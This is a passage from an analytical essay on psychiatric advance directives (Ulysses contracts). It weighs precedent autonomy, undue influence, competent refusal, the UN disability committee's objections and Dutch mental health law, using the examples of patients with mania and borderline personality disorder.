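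The 63% may also be too high. Only half of the eligible patients took part in the first interview, and about a third of those gave no view at three months. About 41% of those first interviewed were known to approve by then. Approval also varied from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis and other characteristics. This suggests that patients' answers reflect how the system treated them as well as whether they needed to be in hospital. The question was whether it was right that they "were admitted to hospital", and a patient could accept the admission but still resent how it was done, such as police coming to their door.

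Approval is more common among people who have recovered their capacity. Psychiatric News, in *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, reported a study in which 83% of patients who had regained capacity said that others had made the right treatment decisions for them, compared with 41% of the 59 patients who had not yet regained it. People may see the need for treatment once they can think clearly, but the difference could also partly reflect how capacity is assessed. The raters in Cairns and colleagues' study suspected that they more readily found capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. If assessors also do this at discharge, some patients are counted as recovered partly because they approve of their treatment.

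Hallich (2024), in *Ulysses revisited*, gives the patient's later approval an even larger role. He argues that a directive can justify compulsory treatment, and so protect the doctor from blame, but that the treatment is right only if the patient consents to it in retrospect. He concludes that directives should not be morally or legally binding.

The distinction between justified and right is useful because a doctor can act well on the available evidence and still do something the patient never accepts. But making rightness depend on later consent has odd results. If Jessica approved after a year and changed her mind after five, her detention would apparently have been right and then wrong. If a patient died in an accident before recovering, there would be no answer to whether the detention was right.

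Approval is even harder to interpret after early treatment, because it is hard to tell whether there was anything to prevent. If a doctor mistakes a well woman's December shopping for mania and her psychiatrist later tells her that they caught the episode in time, she may sincerely thank him for preventing something that was never going to happen. If clinicians treated P so early that he kept his car and furniture, he might conclude that they had overreacted, because he would have no disaster to look back on. In both cases, the person's opinion of the override depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

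Approval after an override is still some evidence of what the person wants, because recovery does not automatically produce it. The survey respondent quoted earlier valued mania even when well, and 37% of those in Priebe and colleagues' study did not rate their admission as right after three months. When someone does approve, it suggests that their earlier request was a settled wish and that the experience was not worse than they had expected. Their approval cannot establish that the certifier correctly identified the episode.

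Whether people renew their directives after clinicians have used them is a better test than whether they feel grateful. Before deciding, they should see the record of who noticed which signs and what other explanations anyone considered, and they should be able to cancel without losing their team's goodwill. Jessica kept her self-binding clause and changed the parts that had gone badly. If Dutch institutions recorded how many people did the same and how many cancelled, they would learn more than from another survey of people who have never had a directive.

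## Whether earlier consent outranks refusal by someone who has lost capacity

Suppose P's episode has begun, an assessor has correctly found that he can no longer decide about treatment, and he refuses to go into hospital. The argument for following his directive anyway has five premises:

- P made the directive competently and freely.
- The directive covers the situation he is now in.
- His present refusal lacks the authority of a competent one.
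- A competent choice stays in force until the person competently changes it.
- The man who signed and the man who refuses are the same person.

If these are all true, the earlier choice governs. Much of the philosophical dispute is about the rule that competent choices stay in force, which philosophers call precedent autonomy. Without that rule, the argument would show only that P's refusal doesn't settle the matter. Clinicians could then treat him for his own good, which is soft paternalism, and use the directive as one piece of evidence about what is good for him. This matters when they disagree with the directive. If his doctors want a longer stay than he agreed to, for example, soft paternalism favours the longer stay, but his earlier choice supports only the shorter one.

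### Pressure to sign

P might sign because his psychiatrist seems to expect it, or because his daughter says she can't go through another episode. He might also have come to believe that people with his diagnosis are dangerous, and so accept more coercion than he otherwise would. *General comment No. 1* (2014), in which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets part of the UN's disability convention, lists fear, aggression, threat, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence. By that standard, what P's daughter says is undue influence if she means it as a threat, but if she is telling the truth about herself, it gives him a reason to sign.

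Gergel and Owen discuss a broader worry, that patients always cooperate with psychiatrists knowing they could be compelled. If that knowledge invalidated P's directive, it would also invalidate his consent to ordinary medication. They reply that P faces repeated compulsory treatment anyway, and that a directive would at least give him some say in it. This answers the general worry well, but it doesn't help someone whose psychiatrist has made continued support depend on signing a directive.

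Gergel and Owen want patients to write directives with their clinicians, without a formal role for relatives. Scholten, quoted in King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023), suggests involving family members or other trusted people. In both cases, someone with a stake in the outcome is present, so an independent person should also see P alone and ask why he wants the directive. The independent statement that Dutch law requires isn't enough, because it concerns capacity, and people with full capacity can still sign because they are afraid.

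In the British survey, Gergel and colleagues found that undue influence and limits on clinical judgement came up in only 12 responses. They suggest that worries about patients' vulnerability may reflect the assumptions of people who have never had such an illness. They may be right, but Britain has no binding directives, so respondents had never faced pressure to sign one.

Undue influence is a reason to reject a particular directive, but it doesn't refute the argument. If P signed because of pressure, he didn't choose freely, so the argument doesn't apply to him.

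### Circumstances P did not foresee

P's directive may no longer suit his circumstances if, for example, he has since developed a kidney condition that makes his chosen drug dangerous. *Self‐binding directives for mental health treatment* (Del Villar and Ryan, 2020) reports that five Australian jurisdictions let clinicians set a directive aside if circumstances have changed and its author would not have intended it to apply. This exception still respects P's choice, because it depends on what he intended. But Queensland and South Australia also let clinicians disregard a directive that they consider inconsistent with good medical practice, and Del Villar and Ryan object that such broad exceptions make directives less useful.

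A narrower test is whether P, when well, would have changed the instruction if he had known the new fact. He would surely have changed it for the kidney condition, but not for his current objection, since he expected to object and wrote the directive for that reason.

P has been in hospital about twenty times and knows that he hates compulsory detention, so he can probably predict how it would feel as well as that he would refuse it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, points out that people are not the best judges of their own interests in circumstances they have never encountered. This is a serious problem for a healthy person making decisions about dementia. A woman who has had only one episode knows much less than P about what she is agreeing to, so her directive should probably expire sooner.

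### Consent that someone has withdrawn

Consent usually ends when a person withdraws it. If P agrees to a blood test and then pulls his arm away, the nurse should stop. By the same reasoning, his directive might lapse as soon as he says no. According to Del Villar and Ryan, a directive in Western Australia lapses if its author changes their mind, even informally and without capacity, so it is unlikely to work for anyone who expects to object when ill. In Victoria, Queensland and the two mainland territories, only a person with capacity can revoke a directive.

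The usual reply is that withdrawing consent, like giving it, is a decision about treatment. If P enrolled in a drug trial while manic, his signature shouldn't count as valid consent. It's hard to see why the same incapacity should leave him able to cancel consent he gave when well.

But a refusal may need less authority than an agreement. Suppose a woman books a tattoo while sober, arrives drunk and tells the tattooist to stop. He should stop, even though she is too drunk to make a valid booking for another one. She loses almost nothing, since she can come back next week. P, however, could lose his home if clinicians stop. Hospital staff already take this kind of harm into account when they prevent a delirious patient from pulling out a drip. A refusal without capacity therefore doesn't cancel the directive, but it is always a reason to hesitate, and the strength of that reason depends on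 how much stopping would harm the person.

### Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness

Dworkin defends precedent autonomy by asking why we let people make their own decisions. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects it because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. He prefers the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. People who decide in advance how others should treat them in dementia are shaping their lives in this way, so he concludes that their decisions should still count after they lose capacity.

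P has a good case on either view. His directive expresses his values, and he knows more about his interests when he is well than when he is manic and certain that nothing is wrong.

Dworkin tests the principle on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one out of weakness. In one version, the man needs blood, finds that he wants to live, and asks for a transfusion while still competent. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him even if they are sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. In the other version, the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he demands one. If he lives, he will regain his competence and be appalled. Dworkin thinks a transfusion in this case would violate his autonomy.

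The man regrets the transfusion in both versions, so regret can't explain the different verdicts. Dworkin argues that a competent plea replaces the old decision because it is a new exercise of autonomy, which a deranged plea is not. If he is right, her clinicians' authority to detain Jessica did not come from her approval after she recovered.

It therefore matters whether mania is more like derangement or weakness of will. Gergel and Owen reject the comparison with weakness of will, which other writers illustrate with savings accounts that penalise early withdrawals. A weak-willed spender spends while knowing that he ought to save. P feels no such conflict in mania, when he says he crosses a bridge in his mind to where he is "no longer rational". Their view seems right about a full episode, but less clearly so about the first days, when P often half knows that he is unwell.

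Dworkin supports his verdict on the deranged man with little beyond his own conviction. That may not persuade someone who would give the transfusion because only a living man can complain about it. P's directive doesn't depend on such a harsh verdict, because following it helps protect P and leaves him free to condemn the decision later.

Dworkin's principle also doesn't quite fit P. It applies to people who have lost the general capacity to live by their own values, which Dworkin distinguishes from the ability to make a particular decision. But a capacity-sensitive directive takes effect when P can no longer decide about treatment, even if he can still choose his friends. Dworkin does suggest that choices radically at odds with someone's earlier values may show a general loss, so the principle might cover P at his worst.

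A narrower principle would be better, under which a competent choice about treatment stands until the person can again decide competently about treatment. Assessors would not have to judge P's mind as a whole, and the directive would have no authority over decisions he can still make. If he can still decide whether to go to church, an instruction to keep him away from church would have no force.

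### Dresser, Jaworska and the interests of the present patient

Dworkin and his best-known critics were writing about dementia. Their standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter (2022) explains in *Advance Directives* that Dworkin later imagined Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and argued that others should follow it. Dresser (1995) replies in *Dworkin on Dementia* that such directives should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

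Dresser had already made a more general argument in 1986, which Jaworska summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. A decision can affect only the present and the future, so whoever makes it should do what is best for the patient from now on. On this view, it is too late to serve interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin answers that some interests don't depend on experience. Preserving a sailor's beloved boat after his death still makes sense for the sailor's sake, and Dworkin thinks the same is true of honouring Margo's wish to avoid life with dementia.

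Whoever is right about Margo, Dresser's argument does little to weaken the case for following P's directive. Margo will never again care about the values behind her directive, but P will probably care about the values behind his within months, when he has to live with whatever is left of his possessions. Even a doctor who considers only P's future has good reason to treat him. The argument would be stronger if the episode were mild and happy and seemed unlikely to harm him.

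Jaworska's own objection is harder to answer because it concerns the refusal itself. She separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them effectively, which Dworkin combines. A person with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to manage their affairs but still care deeply about their family. In Jaworska's view, these values still have authority, and other people should help the person act on them. Carter lists three features that Jaworska uses to distinguish valuing something from merely wanting it: people believe their values are correct, tie them to their self-worth, and think it important to realise them regardless of what they themselves experience.

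P's refusal might have all three features. He could find detention degrading, think less of himself for giving in, and care about this apart from how unpleasant the ward is. Mania doesn't produce this value, since he also hates detention when he is well. But when well, he weighed it against the damage from an untreated episode and chose detention. In mania, he still has the value but can't do the weighing. Following the directive therefore doesn't ignore what he values. Clinicians should also let this value affect how they treat him, for example by keeping the police away if they can.

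Mania can also bring values that P doesn't hold when well, such as a sense of mission. Carter suggests Dworkin could respond that if someone expressed new values under a powerful hallucinogenic drug, we would doubt that those values were really their own. But this response requires a way to tell which values are really P's.

### One person or two

The people around P call him a "different person" when he is manic, and Jessica said that "another personality takes over". If this were literally true, the case for their directives would fail, because nobody can consent to someone else's detention. Some philosophers think that a person survives only while there is enough continuity of memory and personality. Dworkin disagrees, but accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if serious dementia ended a person's existence.

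Gergel and Owen reply that the change in mania is neither complete nor permanent. P still knows who he is and remembers his life, including earlier episodes, and he recovers. Even if mania did make him someone else, he would be giving away another man's furniture, and the owner would be entitled to have someone stop him.

Jeff McMahan's more moderate theory fits P better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that a person's concern for their past and future selves should weaken as the psychological connections between them weaken. Few of these connections may remain in severe dementia, but P keeps many of them even during an episode and regains the rest within months. He therefore has strong reason when well to care what happens to him in mania, and strong reason in mania to care what happens to him when he is well.

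Many supporters of directives claim instead that P is always one person but only his well self is authentic. Gergel and Owen look for the authentic self in values that remain recognisable over time. This suits P, whom everyone regards as himself when he is well. It is harder to apply to someone who is ill as often as they are well, or who has recently changed religion. Carter raises a similar problem for Dworkin, since illness and loss disrupt the lives people plan, and people outgrow values that once seemed essential to them.

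Carter prefers an account adapted from the philosopher John Christman, on which, roughly, a value is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on reflection. But the answer can depend on when the person reflects. P, when well, disowns what he wanted in mania, while Jessica, when manic, disowned her directive as the work of a depressed woman. Choosing between these verdicts requires deciding when the person has the capacity to think the decision through.

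So the argument for following a directive doesn't depend on the idea of a true self. P can accept that his manic wishes are as much his own as any others, and still say that he lacked the capacity to decide about treatment when he had them.

### A calm refusal during mania

P's refusal is easy to discount if he is shouting that he has read every book ever written. It is harder to discount if he calmly tells the assessor that he has lost months of his life in hospital, that the drugs make him sluggish, and that he wrote the directive just after a bad episode, when he was frightened. He says he has thought it over and would rather risk going without treatment. Each point is reasonable, and some may be true.

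Gergel and Owen would treat a clash between his refusal and his long-held beliefs as evidence of incapacity. Such a clash is a good reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't prove incapacity, because people with capacity can also change their minds.

The assessor could ask P what happened last time and whether it might happen again. If he replies that he has discovered a gift for business and can't lose money, he doesn't appreciate his situation, however calm he is, because his refusal rests on a false belief about the risk he wrote the directive to avoid. If he instead describes the lost car and the empty flat, accepts that he could lose everything again, and still prefers that risk to hospital, he may well have capacity. The argument would then not apply to him, because it covers only people who have lost capacity.

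P should also get help with the decision before anyone judges whether he has the capacity to make it. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons*, recommend measures such as a quiet room, time to settle, plainer explanations or the company of a friend. They estimate that the assessment itself takes 20 to 30 minutes. This is a small effort to make before detaining P for weeks, and it might show that he can decide for himself.

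### The disability-rights objection

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the assumption made so far that a refusal can lose its authority when the person loses capacity. It distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity, which is the ability to hold and exercise rights. In its view, everyone has legal capacity, and "perceived or actual deficits in mental capacity" never justify denying it.

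The Committee opposes tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information, saying that they discriminate against people with disabilities in practice and assume that the inner workings of the human mind can be assessed. It wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person, and to help people make their own decisions instead. In its view, states must respect those decisions in a crisis too, so P's refusal would stand. *The PACT advance decision-making template* acknowledges that this position conflicts with precedent autonomy, which depends on a kind of assessment that the Committee considers a violation of human rights.

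The Committee nevertheless supports advance directives. It says that the person should decide when a directive takes effect, and that this should not depend on a finding of incapacity. On its own, this rule would suit P, because he could name fast speech and travel plans as his trigger. Scholten and colleagues recognise this as a capacity-insensitive Ulysses contract, and doubt that the Committee can explain why P's refusal wouldn't revoke it. Elsewhere, the general comment describes directives as useful when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, but P will still be able to communicate his clearly.

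In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities sharpened the conflict by correcting "and" to "or" in its definition of substitute decision-making. The original text used "and" to join three common features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker; and the decision rests on the person's supposed best interests instead of their own will. Because a directive carries out the person's own earlier will, one could argue that it lacked the last feature and fell outside the definition. Under the corrected text, removing P's power to make one decision seems to be enough to count as substitute decision-making.

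The Committee has kept to this position. In 2025 it advised North Korea to abolish all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). But Scholten and colleagues note that two other UN bodies, the Human Rights Committee and the torture-prevention subcommittee, do not support an absolute ban on involuntary treatment.

#### Replies to the Committee

Scholten and colleagues object that the Committee's approach makes directives useless when people most need them. They give the hypothetical example of Daniel, a 23-year-old man with schizophrenia whose directive asks for olanzapine or quetiapine instead of older antipsychotics. In a psychotic episode, he refuses all medication because he thinks the psychiatrist wants to poison him. If his refusal always prevails, clinicians must act as if he had never written the directive.

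The Committee's approach would give full effect to a directive that refused all psychiatric treatment, because Daniel's present wishes would match it. But hardly anyone seems to write one. Scholten and colleagues cite studies of 402 psychiatric directives from the United States, Britain and India, and none of the directives contained a general refusal. People mostly used them to choose between treatments.

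Scholten and colleagues reply to the charge of discrimination that the same test of capacity applies to everyone, that many people with mental disorders pass it, and that many people without one fail. This defends the test better than the way people use it. The woman buying presents in December is assessed because of her diagnosis, while neighbours who buy just as many are not. If she freely chose the warning signs in her directive, she accepted this when she signed it, but patients without directives never did.

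The Committee also has some reason to doubt that people can judge what is in someone else's mind, since there is no gold standard for assessing capacity. But its own approach requires the same kind of judgment, because when nobody can establish what a person wants, the Committee asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

Gergel and Owen argue that P keeps his legal standing and human rights when he lacks capacity, and that respecting him as a legal person should include respecting his request that others help him control himself. If the law does not enforce this request, he loses a power he would otherwise have when he is well. The Committee could answer that the right to take risks and make mistakes, which it explicitly protects, also belongs to P when he is manic. Either choice limits what he can do. P has experienced both states and asks for the limit to apply when he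 is manic, and his request seems a better reason for placing it there than any general theory of legal capacity.

#### A possible compromise

Some writers who share the Committee's aims allow exceptions. Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake, whom Scholten and colleagues discuss, would let a supporter act against a person's present wishes in an emergency if following those wishes would amount to negligence, but they would never allow forced psychiatric treatment. This exception might let a supporter stop P from walking into traffic, but it would not get him the early treatment he wants.

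Bach and Kerzner go further. They would test P's decision-making ability, and if it fell below the threshold, a supporter who knew him well could act on the intentions that best fit his identity. Scholten and colleagues point out that this supporter would probably do the same things as a substitute decision-maker. The main difference is that the law would treat the decision as P's own. That could make it harder to hold the supporter to account, because P would be complaining about a decision that was legally his. If clinicians are going to override P's refusal, it is better for the law to treat it as an override.

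### Consenting to force

Dworkin's Witness asked doctors to leave him alone, whereas P is asking them to detain him and, if necessary, hold him down. Even someone who accepts precedent autonomy may think this difference matters morally.

P's earlier consent doesn't make force any less frightening when it happens. In a reply to Dworkin discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people's control over their experience through their own choices deserves protection even when they lack a fuller capacity for autonomy. An override takes this control away from P for a time, which is a loss even if the override is right.

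Clinicians also have more freedom to decline a request than to ignore a refusal. Under the approach Scholten and colleagues defend, they must respect a competent refusal, but need to provide a requested treatment only if it meets professional standards. An advance request for force should therefore permit force rather than require it, and only if nothing gentler would work and the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Although Scholten and colleagues think Daniel's directive has more authority than his refusal, they are inclined to think that physical compulsion would not be justified, at least at first. They would pause the interview, let him calm down and try to persuade him later.

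Australian law separates consent to treatment from consent to force. Del Villar and Ryan report that the Australian Capital Territory forbids clinicians to detain, restrain or use force on someone to carry out a directive. Queensland allows restraint if the directive specifically authorises it, and the law elsewhere in Australia is unclear. Queensland's rule is better for P. Agreeing to a hospital stay is different from agreeing to be held down for an injection, and his directive should say which he accepts.

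If P's earlier "yes" binds him because it was a competent choice, an earlier "no" should bind his doctors for the same reason. Few legal systems are consistent about this. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, advance refusals of non-psychiatric treatment are binding in Switzerland and the Netherlands, even when they may shorten life, but refusals of psychiatric treatment have less protection in both countries. Dutch law therefore allows P to be held to his consent to psychiatric treatment but gives his refusals less protection. This may be good for his health, but respect for his autonomy can't explain the difference.

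### How often each reason appears

Stephenson and colleagues recorded every reason for or against directives in the 50 articles they reviewed. The table shows the reasons most relevant to the argument.

| Reason | Side | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Directives promote autonomy (all such reasons together) | For | 38 |
| They promote decisions by the authentic self | For | 18 |
| They support precedent autonomy | For | 5 |
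| An earlier competent request justifies the treatment | For | 3 |
| Directives diminish autonomy (all such reasons together) | Against | 26 |
| It is problematic to rank past wishes above present ones | Against | 15 |
| Others may pressure people to accept treatment or admission | Against | 13 |
| Others may pressure people while they draft the directive | Against | 10 |
| The directive does not provide valid consent | Against | 3 |
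| It is unclear what the authentic self is | Against | 3 |

Stephenson and colleagues counted a reason whenever an article mentioned it, even if the article rejected it, so these numbers don't measure how good the reasons are. Of the 18 articles that mention the authentic self as a reason in favour of directives, five are also among the 15 that mention the problem of ranking past wishes above present ones. Most of the articles are conceptual, and only seven include empirical evidence for their conclusions.

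The count also depends on how the researchers grouped the reasons and on how much each author published. They list pressure to accept treatment and pressure during drafting separately, but six articles appear under both. With those six counted once, 17 articles raise undue influence in some form. Spellecy wrote both works that mention protection against weakness of will as a benefit.

Autonomy ranks first on both sides of the table, but we can't tell from the difference between its two figures, 38 and 26, whether directives promote it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that writers mean different things by the word. Detaining P reduces his autonomy if the word means being able to do what he wants at the time, but may increase it if the word means living by his own long-term plans and values.

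A rare objection can still be important. Only three articles say that directives fail to provide valid consent, yet a similar idea is enough to make most self-binding directives ineffective in Western Australia. The disability-rights objection has no entry of its own, probably partly because more than 30 of the articles appeared before 2010, years before the Committee published its general comment. A legislature could still use the full list to check that its statute answers each objection, including those that only one or two people have raised.

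## Refusal by someone who still has capacity, and cancelling a directive

When P starts talking fast and planning a journey, he may still have the capacity to refuse treatment. If he does, one premise of the argument for following his directive is false, because his refusal is as competent as his earlier consent. Overriding that refusal for his own good would be hard paternalism, which is much more difficult to defend than treating someone who lacks the capacity to decide.

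Most defenders of directives avoid the problem by applying them only once the person has lost capacity. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, think this makes the directive useless when it could do the most good. They describe a stage between remission and relapse, which they call spiralling, when the person has warning symptoms but can often still pass a capacity test. Their example is Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. From time to time she decides she has been well long enough to stop her medication. She then becomes distrustful, disappears, lives on the streets and is eventually arrested. Medication restores her health and she goes back to work.

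Standing and Lawlor want a capacity-insensitive directive for people like Lucy. While she was spiralling, it would override her refusal unless there was sufficient evidence that she had genuinely changed her mind.

### Degrees of capacity and lasting values

Standing and Lawlor first argue that capacity comes in degrees. A guitarist becomes more competent with practice, and a legal threshold for competence must be a point on some scale. P might therefore pass the test both when he signs and when he refuses, but have been more capable when he signed. They suggest comparing his capacity at the two times or setting a higher threshold for someone who has a directive.

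Having decided better in the past isn't enough to bind P now. Many people decide less well at eighty than at fifty, and they aren't bound by what they wanted at fifty. A higher threshold for capacity is more plausible, especially if P asks for it himself. His directive could say that once his warning signs appear, he must be able to describe his last few episodes and explain why this one will be different. But this only makes the capacity test harder, and P still goes free if he passes it.

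Standing and Lawlor also ask which decision fits better with what the person finds meaningful in life, such as their relationships or reputation, and they argue that allowing a harm can sometimes be as wrong as causing it. *Binding the Self* (2023) argues more precisely that an earlier decision has authority only if it better expresses the values the person still holds when they refuse. This would release P if he had really stopped caring about his possessions, but not if he still wanted to keep his home and was underestimating the danger.

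Someone has to decide which of these is true, while P, who has capacity, gives his own account of his values. Lundahl and colleagues doubt that clinicians can do this reliably enough to justify detention. People do change, and a patient whose new wishes never count becomes "a prisoner of her previous self". They also suspect that observers judge a wish inauthentic because they dislike its consequences. This seems fair, since few people would question whether Lucy's decision was authentic if she had stopped her medication and stayed well.

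### Waiting to see whether the refusal lasts

A better argument for enforcement relies on uncertainty. Standing and Lawlor use an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in time. A bystander may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Similarly, clinicians may be unable to tell whether P has changed his mind or is spiralling, so they may hold him to his directive until they can tell. He can cancel it afterwards, just as Ulysses could have sailed back to the Sirens once he was out of earshot.

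Gergel and Owen discuss a 2008 paper by Davis on how to justify enforcing a Ulysses contract against someone who is competent to refuse. Davis holds that respecting a person's autonomy means helping him shape his life over time, because he will live with the results long after the episode. On this view, the wishes that dominate over the course of his life can outweigh what he wants during the episode.

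Counting days alone can't settle this, because anyone who changes her mind after ten years has at first held her new view for only a day. Davis's argument works only if P is likely to return to his earlier view. P's clinicians may be able to predict this from his roughly twenty admissions, but they would have much less evidence for someone who has had a single episode.

Both arguments justify a delay better than they justify a course of treatment. The man at the bridge loses a minute, while P could lose six weeks and be medicated by force. There is also a risk that nothing P says will end the delay. If he comes to accept the directive, his clinicians will conclude that he was ill when he refused, and if he keeps refusing, they may conclude that he needs more time. A directive that relies on uncertainty should therefore set a short limit, perhaps three days, after which P's refusal prevails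 if he still has capacity. Three days is too short to treat an episode of mania, but the delay might stop P from giving away his car on the first night.

When P's present wishes conflict with his settled values, Davis sees a reason to overrule his refusal even if it is competent, while Gergel and Owen see a reason to doubt that it is competent. Gergel and Owen's view preserves the principle that people with capacity decide for themselves. But an assessor who thinks that P belongs in hospital could reach the same result as Davis by finding that P lacks capacity, without having to justify overriding a competent refusal.

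### Promises and weakness of will

Another defence compares the directive to a promise, which people have to keep even when they regret making it. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) points out that American contract law rarely releases people from agreements because they regret them, but that courts have hesitated to enforce agreements on matters of great personal significance. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, for example, the highest court of Massachusetts refused to let a woman use frozen embryos against her estranged husband's wishes, although he had signed forms that allowed it, and compulsory psychiatric treatment is at least as personal a matter.

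It is also unclear who could hold P to his promise. If he promised his daughter to go into hospital, she can reproach him for breaking his word, but the promise doesn't normally entitle her to have him taken there by force. If he made the promise to himself, he can release himself. His psychiatrist may have promised to ignore his objections, but people can usually release others from promises made to them. Whether P has given up that power is the question the comparison was meant to settle.

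Weakness of will is a better comparison for some patients. Suppose P says, "I know I should go in, but I can't face it." He still agrees with his directive, so enforcing it would help him do what he thinks best. But if he says he no longer thinks hospital is worth it, he isn't being weak-willed, and this defence of enforcement doesn't apply.

Ordinary remedies for weakness of will also rarely involve force. Gergel and Owen mention the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a lecherous academic who takes his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. He can still do both, but her presence makes them more awkward. P could do something similar by giving his daughter his car keys, or by choosing a savings account that requires a week's notice for withdrawals. These arrangements wouldn't treat his mania, but they would protect some of what he is afraid of losing, without anyone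 having to assess his capacity or restrain him.

### Mill on contracts that give up liberty

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The reason for respecting people's voluntary choices is their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it, so respect for his liberty can't be a reason to hold him to the sale.

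P gives up much less, because his directive covers one kind of treatment for a few weeks and he keeps his right to complain. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill gave a second reason for distrusting irrevocable contracts. People may make them before they have experienced what they are agreeing to, and then cannot escape once experience has shown that they were wrong. P already knows what compulsory treatment is like, so if he can also cancel after each admission, this objection loses most of its force.

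It regains that force if cancelling is difficult. If a directive has no expiry date, P meets its trigger several times a year, and the clinicians who treat him control the cancellation procedure, a single signature could expose him to repeated admissions for the rest of his life, even though each might last only six weeks.

### Borderline personality disorder

Lundahl and colleagues' charge of hard paternalism concerns people with borderline personality disorder, who generally keep their capacity even in a crisis. These patients have intense, rapidly changing emotions and often harm themselves. In Sweden, some go to an emergency unit and accept admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they would otherwise act on a suicidal impulse. Most psychiatrists in two earlier studies by the same researchers recognised this kind of request, although Swedish law does not provide for it.

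Lundahl and colleagues reject the usual arguments for enforcing a directive against a patient who probably still has capacity. Some writers argue that brain processes deprive the patient of free will in a crisis. Lundahl and colleagues answer that if brain processes rule out free will, they rule it out for healthy people too. Others argue that the paternalism is acceptable because the patient chose it. Lundahl and colleagues reply that clinicians would still have to restrain or medicate someone who was probably capable and had changed her mind, and would be responsible for doing so.

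The practical argument for detention is that the patient may die if the doctor refuses her request. Lundahl and colleagues answer that detention may not be safe either. They cite research linking the use of crisis services to later suicide risk in these patients, and a warning in a British guideline that taking over responsibility for a patient can weaken her ability to look after herself. This evidence is suggestive at best. The patients at highest risk probably also use these services the most. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that the research did not examine compulsory care specifically, and that nobody knows whether a single night's detention has these effects.

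They reach a similar conclusion in later work. Holm Bodin (2023), in *A case against compulsory care for borderline personality disorder*, reports that they consider such care unjustified unless the clinician has strong reason to believe that another severe condition has removed the patient's capacity. Lundahl's doctoral thesis found much to indicate that compulsory care does not help these patients, according to Medical Xpress' *New thesis calls compulsory care of people with borderline personality disorder into* (2024).

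Lundahl and colleagues take no position on directives for other diagnoses, but they suggest that a patient's own choice of paternalism might justify a directive for mania, because manic episodes take away capacity. That justification would apply to P only after he has lost capacity. In the first days of an episode, their general rule would leave him free, since they oppose compulsory care whenever there is significant doubt about either incapacity or benefit. P's conviction that medication has helped his manic episodes is a good answer to doubt about benefit, but it doesn't resolve doubt about whether he lacks capacity.

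The two groups also overlap. Gergel and Owen warn that someone with bipolar disorder who also has a personality disorder or an addiction may want a directive for unhealthy reasons, and they rely on the clinician to recognise this.

### Competent refusal in Dutch law

The Netherlands introduced directives partly because patients wanted them. Gergel and Owen report that service-user organisations were dissatisfied with 1994 reforms that made compulsory treatment depend on immediate risk. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, an early Dutch proposal, would have let people arrange in advance to be admitted even if they later refused and did not meet the legal criterion of danger.

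Gergel and Owen call the 2008 rules "non-capacity based" because courts did not have to find a loss of capacity before admission. But the legislature does not seem to have intended to override people who still had capacity. The preamble published in the Staatsblad refers to patients who had agreed to treatment while they had capacity, which implies that they would later lack it. Gergel and Owen report that Dutch supporters of directives also considered loss of capacity necessary.

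The current Act, the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), gives capable refusal explicit protection. Under Article 2:1(6), clinicians and officials must honour a person's wishes and preferences about compulsory care unless:

- the person cannot reasonably judge their interests in the matter;
- the person's life is in acute danger;
- there is a considerable risk that someone else will suffer death, serious injury, serious psychological, material, immaterial or financial harm, serious neglect, social ruin or serious damage to their development;
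- the general safety of people or property is in danger.

Article 2:1(6) makes no exception for someone who has signed a directive, or for harm to oneself unless it puts one's life in acute danger. The threat of financial ruin can count as serious harm and so help to justify compulsory care. But if P can still judge his interests, the article protects his freedom to give away his own car, though not to empty his daughter's savings account.

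In *The role of patient competence in the new Dutch statute*, Vellinga, Hein and colleagues also conclude that clinicians must respect a competent refusal unless there is a danger to life or a risk to others. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, count this rule among the parts of the Act meant to strengthen patients' autonomy.

Article 2:1(6) protects P less firmly than it appears to. It refers to the person's wishes but does not specify which ones count when P's directive and his present refusal conflict. If he is capable now, the natural answer is his present refusal. But the government's memorandum on Internetconsultatie.nl describes the Act's general principles, including this one, as standards to which officials can be held, not as legally enforceable rules. It also says that care providers should honour capable refusal "where possible". P could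 therefore demand reasons for an override but might not be able to prevent it by relying on Article 2:1(6) alone.

The gap in capacity testing for admission, which Vellinga and colleagues also note, weakens the protection further. If P objects mainly to being in hospital, clinicians may not have to do the assessment that would show he can still decide.

### Who controls cancellation

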